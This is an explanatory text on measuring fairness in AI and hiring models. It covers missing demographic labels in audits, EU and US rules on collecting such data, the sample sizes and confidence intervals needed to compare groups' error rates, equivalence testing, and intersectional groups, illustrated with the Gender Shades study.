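New York City requires employers to publish audits of some automated hiring tools. The audits must include each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several, far more applicants were missing this information than had it recorded.

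The auditors left these applicants out of their calculations. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much that could matter by supposing that all x applicants without a label belonged to the same group:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of the most-selected group. The ratio of the two selection rates is 0.9, which passes the four-fifths rule of thumb. Another 50 applicants did not report their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true rate for Black applicants would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 95/150, or about 63%, and the ratio would be about 1.27.

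Using these bounds, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, in audits that stated how many labels were missing. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely all to come from one group. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among applicants with labels, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, if a fifth of the labelled applicants were Black, only 10 of the missing 50 would be, and even if the tool rejected all 10 the ratio would be 0.82. These figures say how many failures the audits could have hidden, not how many there were. They are still a good reason to distrust a narrow pass when many labels are missing. (Slightly more than half of the audits already reported at least one ratio below 0.8.)

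Missing labels may do less damage during training. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits on US census survey records, using four prediction tasks. Each audit compared ordinary training with four alternatives, most of them fairness methods, and recommended one. Tomar ran each audit with all race and sex labels, then with 20% to 100% of them hidden. Some runs hid a larger share of labels for people outside the largest group. Across 22,400 comparisons, hiding labels changed the recommendation 37.3% of the time.

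But rerunning the audit with every label present changed the recommendation more often than hiding labels did, 53.8% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each rerun also drew a different sample of records, whereas hiding labels kept the sample the same. The results suggest that the choice of method was already unstable, and that a team should rerun its comparison a few times before blaming a changed result on missing labels. They don't prove that missing labels are harmless.

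The recommendation changed more often when more group labels were missing, from 20.1% of comparisons with 80% of the labels available to 60.2% with none. The 60.2% figure exaggerates the effect because two of the alternatives rely on group labels and, without them, produce exactly the same model as ordinary training. Counting identical models as one lowers the figure to 43.7%.

Tomar hid group labels only from the training methods and kept all of them for evaluation. In practice, a team that lacks labels for training usually lacks them for testing too, so it faces the uncertainty that Gerchick and colleagues calculated. A team that can label only part of its data should therefore probably start with the test set.

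### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

European data protection law generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Disability usually counts as health data. Sex and age are not special categories, so they are easier to record. Inferring a label doesn't avoid the law, because an inferred characteristic can also be personal data.

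Article 4a of the AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The article is part of a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists six conditions that an organisation must meet in addition to complying with ordinary data protection law.

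1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
2. Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people have access, under duties of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to it.
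5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

"Correction" presumably includes fairness training, though the article names no method. Read literally, the fourth condition would stop a team from sending its labels to an outside auditor. The fifth makes it harder to monitor a model over time, because a team that has narrowed a gap and deleted its labels would need to collect new ones to check whether the gap returns after the next update.

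The AI Act previously gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. Article 4a extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of all other AI systems and models. Those newly covered qualify only if the possible bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The makers of a comment classifier might now qualify if its errors threatened free expression. The extension does not require anyone to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems do have that duty, but the same amendments postponed it, until December 2027 for recruitment and lending. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they can use the permission while they prepare.

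In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the extension in principle but objected that the first draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary". They asked the legislators to restore the stricter wording, limit the new permission to serious cases and give examples. The final law restores "strictly necessary", and its preamble gives the example of biased scoring tools for public permits and licences, which could exclude some groups from public services.

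The European Disability Forum (EDF) wants developers to find and correct bias, but in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* it objects that organisations can use people's sensitive data without their consent. It also objects that employers and public bodies will often judge for themselves whether they need the data and whether they have kept to the limits. EDF fears that companies will treat disabled people's data as free raw material. For instance, the developer of a sign language system needs recordings of people's faces and movements, and could profit from them without paying the signers or giving them any say. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked legislators to exclude children's data from Article 4a, but the final text does not exclude it.

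The complaint about self-policing is hard to dismiss, because an organisation's records let a regulator check the organisation's reasoning only if the regulator asks to see them. Requiring consent would give people control, but those who agreed might differ from those who refused, which could make the measured gap wrong. Bogen cites Microsoft research which found that disabled people were open to sharing data if it would help disability communities, and were most comfortable when disability organisations took part in collecting it. Involving those organisations would answer part of EDF's objection and might improve response rates.

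The AI Act also limits the use of software to label people by group. It bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, religion or sexual orientation, but the ban doesn't cover labelling a lawfully acquired set of images.

### The end of US workforce reports

In December 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to end its annual workforce reports, removing a reason for US employers to keep group labels. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, have had to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their workers in ten job categories on a form called the EEO-1. When workers declined to answer, employers could record what an observer perceived. The commission had proposed this change in July, as Greene (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*.

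The commission argued that the reports were unnecessary and burdensome, and might encourage discrimination. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, told NPR that some companies had used the figures to favour women and minorities in hiring and promotion. She said the commission could still subpoena data during an investigation, but a subpoena helps only once the commission has begun to suspect an employer. Karla Gilbride, its general counsel under President Biden, replied that investigators had used the reports to decide which employers to look at, and that their work would now be slower.

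The reports gave large companies a reason to record every worker's race and sex, and a team testing a promotion model could use those records. They didn't supply labels for testing a hiring model, because they counted employees, not applicants. Companies may now stop keeping the records. Lucas also thinks that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know its workers' race and gender, so developers may find it harder to get the labels even where they exist. A smaller complication is that New York City uses the EEO-1 to define the race and sex categories its hiring audits must cover.

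## How many examples it takes to measure a group's error rate

Once a team knows who belongs to each group, it can measure the model's error rate in each one. The measured rate will still differ from the true rate, which is the rate across every case the model will ever handle. The likely size of the difference depends mostly on how many relevant examples the team has from that group.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 8 of 100 acceptable comments from one group. The measured false positive rate is 8%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 15%, so the true rate could be half the measured rate or almost double it. The method used to calculate a 95% confidence interval produces a range that contains the true value in 95% of samples.

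### The margin of error for one group

This interval comes from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It keeps every candidate true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. If the true rate were 15%, the measured rate would have a standard error, or typical distance from the truth, of √(0.15 × 0.85/100) = 3.6 percentage points. The observed 8% would then be 1.96 standard errors too low. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so 15% is the highest rate that Wilson's method keeps. The lowest is 4.1%. The general formula for the two ends is

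(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of examples and z is 1.96.

Many textbooks give a simpler interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which calculates the standard error from the measured rate. In this example it gives 2.7% to 13.3%. It fails when a group has no measured errors, because 0 out of 10 gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true rate is certain. In that case, the "rule of three" puts the upper 95% limit at about 3/n. Slides from NIST (2015) show that for 10 trials the rule gives 30%, compared with an exact limit of 26%, and describe the rule as satisfactory from 30 trials upwards. A group with 30 acceptable comments and no false positives could therefore still have a true rate of nearly 10%.

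Wilson's interval and the closely related Jeffreys interval scored best in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compared methods for small AI evaluations on simulated right-or-wrong results. It scored each method on how narrow its intervals were and how often they contained the true value. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses Wilson's method to report how well medical models perform within groups of patients.

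For planning, the simple formula is accurate enough, and a team can solve it for n. To get a margin of m on either side,

n = z² × p(1 − p)/m²

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%, so 385 examples are enough for a margin of 5 points whatever the true rate is. A team that expects a rate near 8% needs only 114 examples for the same margin.

These figures rely on the normal distribution, which only approximates how measured rates vary. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation and guarantees the same margin for any true rate if n is at least ln(2/0.05)/(2m²), which comes to 738, nearly twice as many examples. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) derives similarly general guarantees for a harder problem, auditing a model whose owner may change it afterwards. For a single error rate in a test set of a few hundred, the approximation is good enough, and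 the extra 353 examples would usually be more useful for measuring another group.

### Comparing two groups

A common shortcut for comparing groups is to check whether their confidence intervals overlap, but it misses real gaps. Suppose a model's true positive rate is 80% in one group and 75% in another, with 1,000 positives in each. The separate intervals are 77% to 82% and 72% to 78%, which overlap. The interval for the gap itself is

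0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.75 × 0.25/1,000)

or 1.3 to 8.7 points. It excludes zero, so the gap is statistically significant.

With fewer examples, a test would usually miss the same gap. With 200 positives in each group, the chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, called the test's statistical power, is only about 22%. The measured gap would have to exceed about 8 points to be significant, so a test this small overstates the gap whenever it detects it.

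Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the sample a team needs to reach a chosen power. It uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Examples needed, both groups together | To be found |
| p₁ | Share of them from group 1 | 0.5 |
| σ₁², σ₂² | Variance that one example contributes in each group | 0.16, 0.1875 |
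| τ | True gap the team wants to detect | 0.05 |
| U | Gap the team will tolerate | 0 |
| zα | Standard errors by which the measured gap must exceed U to be significant | 1.96, for a 5% significance level |
| zβ | Standard errors of safety needed to reach the chosen power | 0.842, for 80% power |

The derivation takes five steps.

1. A rate r that a team measures on n₁ examples has variance r(1 − r)/n₁, so each example contributes σ₁² = r(1 − r). For true positive rates of 80% and 75%, the contributions are 0.16 and 0.1875.
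2. The two groups' samples are independent, so their variances add. The standard error of the gap is SE = √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂).
3. The test reports a gap if the measured gap is larger than U + zα × SE.
4. If the true gap is τ, the measured gap will be larger than τ − zβ × SE in 80% of samples.
5. The test therefore has 80% power when τ − zβ × SE equals U + zα × SE, or τ − U = (zα + zβ) × SE.

Replacing n₁ with p₁n and n₂ with (1 − p₁)n, then solving for n, gives

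n = (zα + zβ)² × (σ₁²/p₁ + σ₂²/(1 − p₁)) / (τ − U)²

In the example, (1.96 + 0.842)² is 7.85, the middle bracket is 0.32 + 0.375 = 0.695, and (τ − U)² is 0.0025. The result is 2,182 positives, or 1,091 from each group.

The target gap affects the required sample size more than anything else in the formula. Halving it to 2.5 points (80% against 77.5%) raises the requirement from 1,091 to about 4,200 positives per group. Tolerating some gap also raises the requirement. If the team accepts a gap of 2 points and wants to detect one of 5, it has to distinguish values only 3 points apart, which takes 3,031 positives per group. Testing ten groups with a Bonferroni correction would raise the original 1,091 to about 1,850.

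Singh and colleagues test only whether the group they expect to fare worse actually does. A one-directional test like this at the 5% level needs a zα of 1.645, which would lower the requirement to 860 positives per group. But they use 1.96, the value for detecting a gap in either direction, which is safer because a team can be wrong about which group fares worse.

### Positives and negatives, not people

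All 1,091 examples in each group must be actually positive, because the true positive rate is calculated only from positive examples. If 10% of a group's examples are positive, the team needs 10,910 examples from that group. If the group makes up 2% of the data, a random sample would need about 545,000 records to include that many.

A sample that large would also include 49 times as many people from outside the group, so the estimate of their error rate would be almost exact. The comparison would then need only 599 positives from the small group instead of 1,091. That reduces the random sample to about 300,000 records, which is still more than most teams can label.

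Measuring false positive rates can take far fewer examples. To detect a difference between 5% and 10%, also a gap of 5 points, a team needs 432 negatives per group. When 90% of people are negative, that takes 480 people from each group, compared with 10,910 for the true positive rate. The number is smaller because negatives are more common here and because rates near zero vary less from sample to sample than rates near 50%. A test set can therefore be large enough to detect a difference between groups in wrongful flags but much too small to detect one in missed threats.

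Other rates have other denominators. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged examples that are truly positive, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged examples that are truly negative. The team can't fix either denominator in advance, because the model decides how many examples to flag. To find the variance for the positive predictive value, v, when the model flags a share s of all examples:

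1. Give each example a score of 1 − v if the model flags it correctly, −v if the model flags it wrongly, and 0 if the model doesn't flag it.
2. These scores average zero, because correct flags make up a share v of all flags. Their variance is s × (v(1 − v)² + (1 − v)v²), which simplifies to s × v(1 − v).
3. In a large sample, the error in the measured value is close to the average score divided by s. Dividing by s divides the variance by s², leaving v(1 − v)/s for each example.

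The same argument works for any rate if we replace s with the share of examples in that rate's denominator. The next table applies it to the 100 comments in the earlier test set that mention a disability. Of these, 20% are abusive, and the classifier flags 35%.

| Rate | Variance per example | Measured value | 95% margin with 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, s | s(1 − s) | 35% | ±9 points |
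| True positive rate, t | t(1 − t)/share truly positive | 75% | ±19 points |
| False positive rate, f | f(1 − f)/share truly negative | 25% | ±9 points |
| Positive predictive value, v | v(1 − v)/s | 43% | ±16 points |
| Negative predictive value, w | w(1 − w)/(1 − s) | 92% | ±6 points |

The 100 comments measure the false positive rate about twice as precisely as the true positive rate, because the first rate uses the 80 acceptable comments and the second uses only the 20 abusive ones. The two rates are equally far from 50%, so the difference in precision comes entirely from these counts.

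Singh and colleagues found even larger differences in the sample size needed for a model that uses US census survey data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Comparing Black and white people, they needed 855 people to detect the 9-point gap in selection rates and 1,379 to detect the 11-point gap in true positive rates. For negative predictive values they needed 846,671, because the gap was only 0.3 points. A gap that small is probably not worth detecting, so a team should decide which gaps would matter before calculating the sample size.

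### Oversampling and dividing the sample

A team that has group labels before testing can draw 10,910 people from the 2% group and as many from everyone else, for a total of 21,820 instead of the 300,000 needed in a random sample. If it also knows the true outcomes, as a lender does for past loans, it can select 1,091 positives from each group and test the model on 2,182 records.

Oversampling a group leaves its own error rates unchanged but distorts any figure for the whole population, so the team must reweight the groups to their real shares before reporting overall accuracy. Sampling by outcome also distorts predictive values. If half of the test set is positive but only 10% of real cases are, a positive prediction will look much more reliable than it is.

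An equal split between groups is not always the most efficient one. The best split, which statisticians call Neyman allocation, takes examples from each group in proportion to σ, the square root of its variance per example:

p₁ = σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂)

With true positive rates of 80% and 75%, and only positives in the sample, group 1 should supply 48% of the examples. This takes 2,179 examples in total, compared with 2,182 for an equal split, so the team may as well use the equal split.

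Neyman allocation helps more when positives are scarcer in one group. Suppose 40% of group A is truly positive but only 5% of group B, with the same two true positive rates as before. Sampling the groups equally would take about 26,100 people in total. Only 1 in 20 people sampled from B can be used to estimate its true positive rate, so each person in B contributes much more variance. Neyman allocation takes three-quarters of the sample from B and lowers the total to about 20,700. If people in B also cost more to recruit, the standard extension of the rule divides each σ by the square root of the cost per person, which moves some of the sample back to A.

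Adding examples from a large comparison group soon stops helping and can't fully make up for a shortage in the other group. To detect a gap of 5 points with 80% power, a team needs at least 589 positives from the group with the 75% rate, even if it has unlimited examples from the other.

All of these calculations require the team to guess the rates before measuring them. Singh and colleagues suggest basing these guesses on training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study. They warn that using a pilot to determine the main sample can bias the final estimate, and recommend pooling the pilot's results with the main study's to avoid this.

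### The smallest gap a sample can reveal

Often the data already exist and the team can't collect more. It can then solve the formula for the gap instead of the sample size:

minimum detectable gap = (zα + zβ) × √(σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂)

The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap that a test on the sample would detect with the chosen power. The comment test set has 20 abusive comments that mention a disability and 200 that don't, so the minimum detectable gap in true positive rates is about 28 points, far above the measured gap of 5. For false positive rates, the minimum is about 14 points, below the measured gap of 20.

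Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, used this measure to interpret an audit of simulated medical records. They trained models to predict 16 diseases and compared groups defined by 15 attributes, such as age and insurance. For each attribute they recorded the largest gap between any two groups in true or false positive rates. They calculated the minimum detectable gap from the number of positives in the attribute's smallest group. Five of the attributes show how the two compare:

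| Attribute | Average largest gap (points) | Positives in smallest group | Minimum detectable gap (points) | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 51 | 39 | 29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 | 149 | 15 | 0 of 16 |

Race had a larger gap than food security, but the gap was significant for fewer diseases because the smallest racial group had only nine positives. The age gap was never significant. Roy and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the models treat age groups the same, since the gap was 11 points and the data could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. Across the 15 attributes, significance correlated more strongly with the gap divided by its minimum detectable size (a rank correlation of 0.78) than with the gap alone (0.56).

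By this measure, 12 of the 15 attributes had too little data for the gaps they showed. That count is probably too high, because seven of the 12 had significant gaps for every disease. The calculation assumes that both groups in a comparison are as small as the attribute's smallest group, but the largest gap may be between two larger groups. A team should calculate the minimum number of examples separately for each pair of groups it compares.

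Teams should also not copy *KAISEN*'s estimate that detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes about 8,000 examples per group. The paper's own table gives a power of 73% at that size. For 1,000 examples per group, the table lists a minimum detectable gap of 4.6 points but a power of only 15% for detecting 5 points. These can't both be right, because a sample that detects 4.6 points with 80% power must detect 5 points slightly more often. The power column fits a true gap of about 1.5 points, which is 5 points multiplied by the paper's reference rate of 30%, so the simulation may have scaled the gap down by mistake. The results in the table above come from the formula that Roy and colleagues use for the individual attributes, which gives about 1,320 positives per group for a 5-point gap.

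### Testing the rules of thumb

Teams often set a fixed minimum, such as 30 or 100 examples per group. The formula shows how useful these minimums are when the better-served group has a true positive rate of 80% and both groups are the same size.

| Examples per group | 95% interval around a measured 80% | Minimum detectable gap if all are positive | Minimum detectable gap if 10% are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
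| 30 | 63% to 90% | 33 points | None |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 18 points | Over 50 points |
| 500 | 76% to 83% | 7.5 points | 25 points |
| 1,000 | 77% to 82% | 5.2 points | 18 points |

In the first row, each group has 30 people, of whom 10%, or three, are positive. Even if the model found all three positives in one group and none in the other, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.10, so no result could be significant.

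In speaker recognition, which identifies people by their voices, the "rule of 30" refers to 30 errors. With 30 errors, the standard error is about 1/√30, or 18%, of the error rate, so a 90% interval extends about 30% of the rate in each direction. At a false positive rate of 8%, a team would need about 375 negatives to see 30 errors. According to the NIST slides, the rule should not be read as an instruction to keep testing until 30 errors appear.

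Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use 30 differently, to decide whether the normal approximation is safe when comparing selection rates. They require at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group, and otherwise use a Bayesian test. A group of 100 with a 10% selection rate would fail because it has only ten selected people.

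They also show that some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. If a model rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can show that the group is worse off. A simple calculation gives nearly the same limit. If the model treated a group of 35 like everyone else, it would reject all of them with probability 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the usual cut-off in each direction for a two-sided test at the 5% level.

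Medical researchers testing a prediction model on new patients often look for 100 events, meaning patients who had the outcome. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on samples drawn repeatedly from a large data set, and recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a similar recommendation of 100 events and 100 non-events, preferably over 250 of each, but found simulation-based calculations more reliable than rules of thumb.

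These rules are correctly stated in terms of events, which are positives. But according to *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, they are meant to give 80% power to detect whether one model's accuracy differs from a preset value. Comparing two groups is harder because both rates are uncertain. With 100 positives in each group, a team can reliably detect only gaps of about 18 percentage points or more. With 250, the minimum is about 11.

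More recent medical guidance recommends calculating sample size from the precision a study needs. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* reports that many published studies are too small. To illustrate the danger, it simulates a model whose predicted risks are correct and tests it on 100 samples of 100 patients, with about 43 events per sample.

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other predicting health insurance coverage. Estimates of the gap between groups varied widely when the audit had fewer than 1,000 records in total across both groups. In one case, where the true gap in selection rates was 7 percentage points, the wrong group appeared disadvantaged in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records and in 25% of samples of 500.

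Random sampling alone would mislead auditors less often. With the racial mix in the reoffending data, about 1% of samples of 1,000 and 6% of samples of 500 should point the wrong way, even at the selection rate that makes estimates least precise. Zaccour and colleagues also resampled the data within each audit and repeated the experiment on many training and audit splits, which probably accounts for much of the extra spread. Real audits can have other sources of variation, but the experiment's percentages shouldn't be taken as the error rate of an ordinary audit with 1,000 records.

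Nor does anything special happen at 1,000. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so going from 500 to 1,000 records narrows an interval by about 30%, as does going from 5,000 to 10,000. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, 1,000 random records contain about 20 members. (A minimum of 5,000 examples, which some guidance on fairness training gives, concerns how much data a model needs to learn from.)

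A fixed minimum number of examples can still be useful for deciding which results to leave out of a report, but meeting it does not prove that the test could have found a problem.

### Verdicts close to the limit

Many audits compare a measured gap with a fixed limit and report a pass or a fail. If the gap's confidence interval includes the limit, a different sample could easily have reversed the verdict. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, found that such verdicts can also change when the test records stay the same.

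Zhang and Chu audited two conventional models and a language model on income, employment, mortgage and hospital data, with a limit of 5 points on each gap. They kept each trained model, its test data and its decision threshold fixed, and changed how the computer carried out the calculations. Companies often run models with less precise numbers to save money, and the rounding can move a score across the threshold. Low-precision configurations changed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose 95% interval included the limit, and none of the other 43. In a second, larger language model, these configurations changed 2 of the 5 verdicts whose interval included the limit, and none of the other 15.

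In one of those cases, the larger model's selection rates for men and women differed by 5.7 points, with an interval from 4.3 to 7.0, so it failed the audit. After conversion to a common 8-bit format, the model had a gap of 4.2 points and passed, but it also selected 54% of people, up from 45%. When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version had a gap of 5.4 points and failed, so the new format had not made the model meaningfully fairer.

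The pattern has exceptions. At a different decision threshold, an 8-bit configuration passed a test that the original had failed, even though the original's interval, 6.5 to 8.1 points, was well clear of the limit. Zhang and Chu also chose to divide the first set of verdicts this way after seeing the results, although they fixed the rule in advance for the larger model. An interval measures only sampling uncertainty, so it can't cover every change in how a company runs its model. But it does show which verdicts were doubtful to begin with, and an audit that reports only "pass" or "fail" leaves that out.

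### Finding no gap and showing that a gap is small

Suppose a developer tests 100 positives in each of two groups and measures true positive rates of 80% and 74%. The difference isn't statistically significant, so the developer accurately reports no evidence of bias. But the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −6 to 18 points, so the model could be missing far more of the second group's positives. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), which evaluates software for deciding whether an insurer will cover a treatment, uses significance tests only as a first screen because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that groups are similar.

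Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend equivalence testing for showing that a gap is small. The method comes from drug regulation, where manufacturers use it to show that two medicines work alike. A team first sets a tolerance, the largest gap it would accept. The test then assumes that the true gap is at least that large, and the model passes only if the data rule this out.

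The team calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two tests, each at the 5% level, one for a gap in each direction. The method has three possible verdicts.

- **Pass:** the whole interval is within the tolerance.
- **Fail:** the whole interval is outside it.
- **Insufficient information:** the interval includes the limit, so the team needs more data.

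With a tolerance of 5 points, the earlier comment classifier and an invented loan model would get these verdicts:

| Comparison | Measured gap | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, true positive rate (20 and 200 positives) | 5 points | −12 to 22 | Insufficient information |
| Comments, false positive rate (80 and 800 negatives) | 20 points | 12 to 28 | Fail |
| Loans, true positive rate (5,000 positives per group) | 1 point | −0.3 to 2.3 | Pass |
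| Loans, true positive rate (50,000 positives per group) | 1 point | 0.6 to 1.4 | Pass |

An ordinary significance test would report a gap in the last row but not in the third, although the measured gap is the same. With enough data, it flags differences too small to matter. More data makes it easier for a model with a small gap to pass an equivalence test.

If both groups' true positive rates are exactly 80%, the team needs 1,097 positives per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 5 points. The formula in Huang and Hooker gives 792, but it accounts for the confidence interval crossing only one of the two 5-point limits. When the true gap is zero, the interval can cross either limit, so 792 positives per group would give only a 60% chance of showing that the gap is under 5 points. If the true positive rates are actually 80% and 78%, the requirement rises to about 2,280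 per group because the gap is closer to the limit.

The choice of test also affects a developer's incentives. When "no significant gap" counts as a pass, a developer with little data on a group is more likely to pass, and collecting more can only lower that chance. Equivalence testing instead rewards the developer for collecting more data. Singh and colleagues suggest the usual test for outside auditors who want to show that a model is unfair, and the reversed test for internal teams that want to show it is fair.

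No formula can set the tolerance. Huang and Hooker take theirs from regulation, such as a 5% limit on price differences in Colorado's draft insurance rules. They also insist that auditors set it before seeing the data, since a developer could otherwise choose one just wide enough to pass.

The verdict for a small group will often be "insufficient information". With a tolerance of 5 points and groups of equal size, each group needs at least 347 positives for the interval to be narrow enough to pass, even if both measured true positive rates are exactly 80%.

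## Small groups and groups formed by crossing attributes

Separate checks by race and sex can miss failures that affect only a combination of the two, as with the earlier classifier that selected only Black men and white women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued in 1989 that neither race nor sex alone explains the discrimination Black women face. To find such failures, a team has to measure intersectional groups, formed by crossing two or more attributes, but each added attribute divides the data further.

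### How crossing uses up the data

Crossing two sexes, seven race categories, five age bands and disability status (yes or no) makes 2 × 7 × 5 × 2 = 140 groups. A test set of 100,000 records holds an average of 714 per group. If 10% of records are truly positive, a group of that size has about 71 positives. If the true positive rate is 80% for everyone else, a team could reliably detect a gap in that rate of about 16 points between one such group and the rest, or about 21 points between two such groups.

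Real groups are much less equal in size. Suppose one race category makes up 0.5% of the 100,000 people, or 500. If half of them are women, a fifth of those women are in the oldest age band, and a tenth of those older women are disabled, 5 people remain. The expected number of actual positives among them is 0.5, so the group will usually have none, which leaves its true positive rate undefined.

Crossing just two or three attributes can also produce very small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women, 620 were in the oldest age band, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Crossing race, age and sex made 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 patients. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) reports that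 crossing race with ten-year age bands leaves many groups with one person each in the census income data that many fairness papers use.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) treats this as both a moral and a statistical problem, and proposes testing whether performance is good enough for each group rather than equal across groups. With 140 groups, that means 140 tests instead of 9,730 comparisons between pairs. However, a minimum standard allows any gap between groups that meet it, and a group of five is still too small to test.

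### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, made the best-known case for crossing attributes. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Their test set held official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the share of women in parliament and the range of skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker".

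| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned women, if the two effects simply added up | 7.7% | 5.9% | 18.8% |

The last row is calculated from the others by taking the error rate for lighter-skinned men and adding the increase for darker skin (among men) and the increase for women (among lighter-skinned people). All three programs did much worse on darker-skinned women than this predicts. Checking sex and skin type separately would have revealed gaps, but not that they were concentrated in one group. Microsoft's error rate for women as a whole was 10.7%, which is far from the rate for either lighter-skinned or darker-skinned women.

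(The study defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, but the figures make sense only as the share of each group's faces that a program got wrong. In the South African portraits, Microsoft's program mislabelled only darker-skinned women. Labelling them as men would lower the predictive value for darker-skinned men, yet the study gives that as 100%.)

The test set had only about 271 darker-skinned women, but the gaps between groups were large enough to detect with that sample. The 95% interval around Microsoft's 20.8% error rate for these women runs from about 16% to 26%, far above the rates for the other three groups.

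Earlier test sets had too few darker-skinned women for researchers to measure this group nearly as well. In IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures, 4.4% (22 people) were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. The larger Adience set had about 162 darker-skinned women among 2,194 people.

Photograph quality can't fully explain the errors, even if the African parliaments published worse portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included many people of both skin types. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%. They did not conclude that skin colour itself must be the cause, since it may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

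Barocas and colleagues report that a later study found the three companies had addressed the gaps. They also report that one of the companies then announced it would stop developing face-based systems, and another that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments. NIST's comparison of face recognition systems followed in 2019. The 2017 error rates are therefore a poor guide to current products, but they are still good evidence of what checking sex and skin type separately can hide.

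### Gaps that chance creates

Teams often summarise results across many groups by the gap between the best and worst. This exaggerates differences when groups are small. If a model has a true positive rate of 80% in all 140 groups, and each group has 71 positives, each measured rate has a standard error of 4.7 points. The highest and lowest measured rates will typically be about 25 points apart, although there is no real gap.

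Lum and colleagues show that this upward bias affects all the common summaries they examined, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest. For the variance between groups, they derive its size:

expected measured variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance

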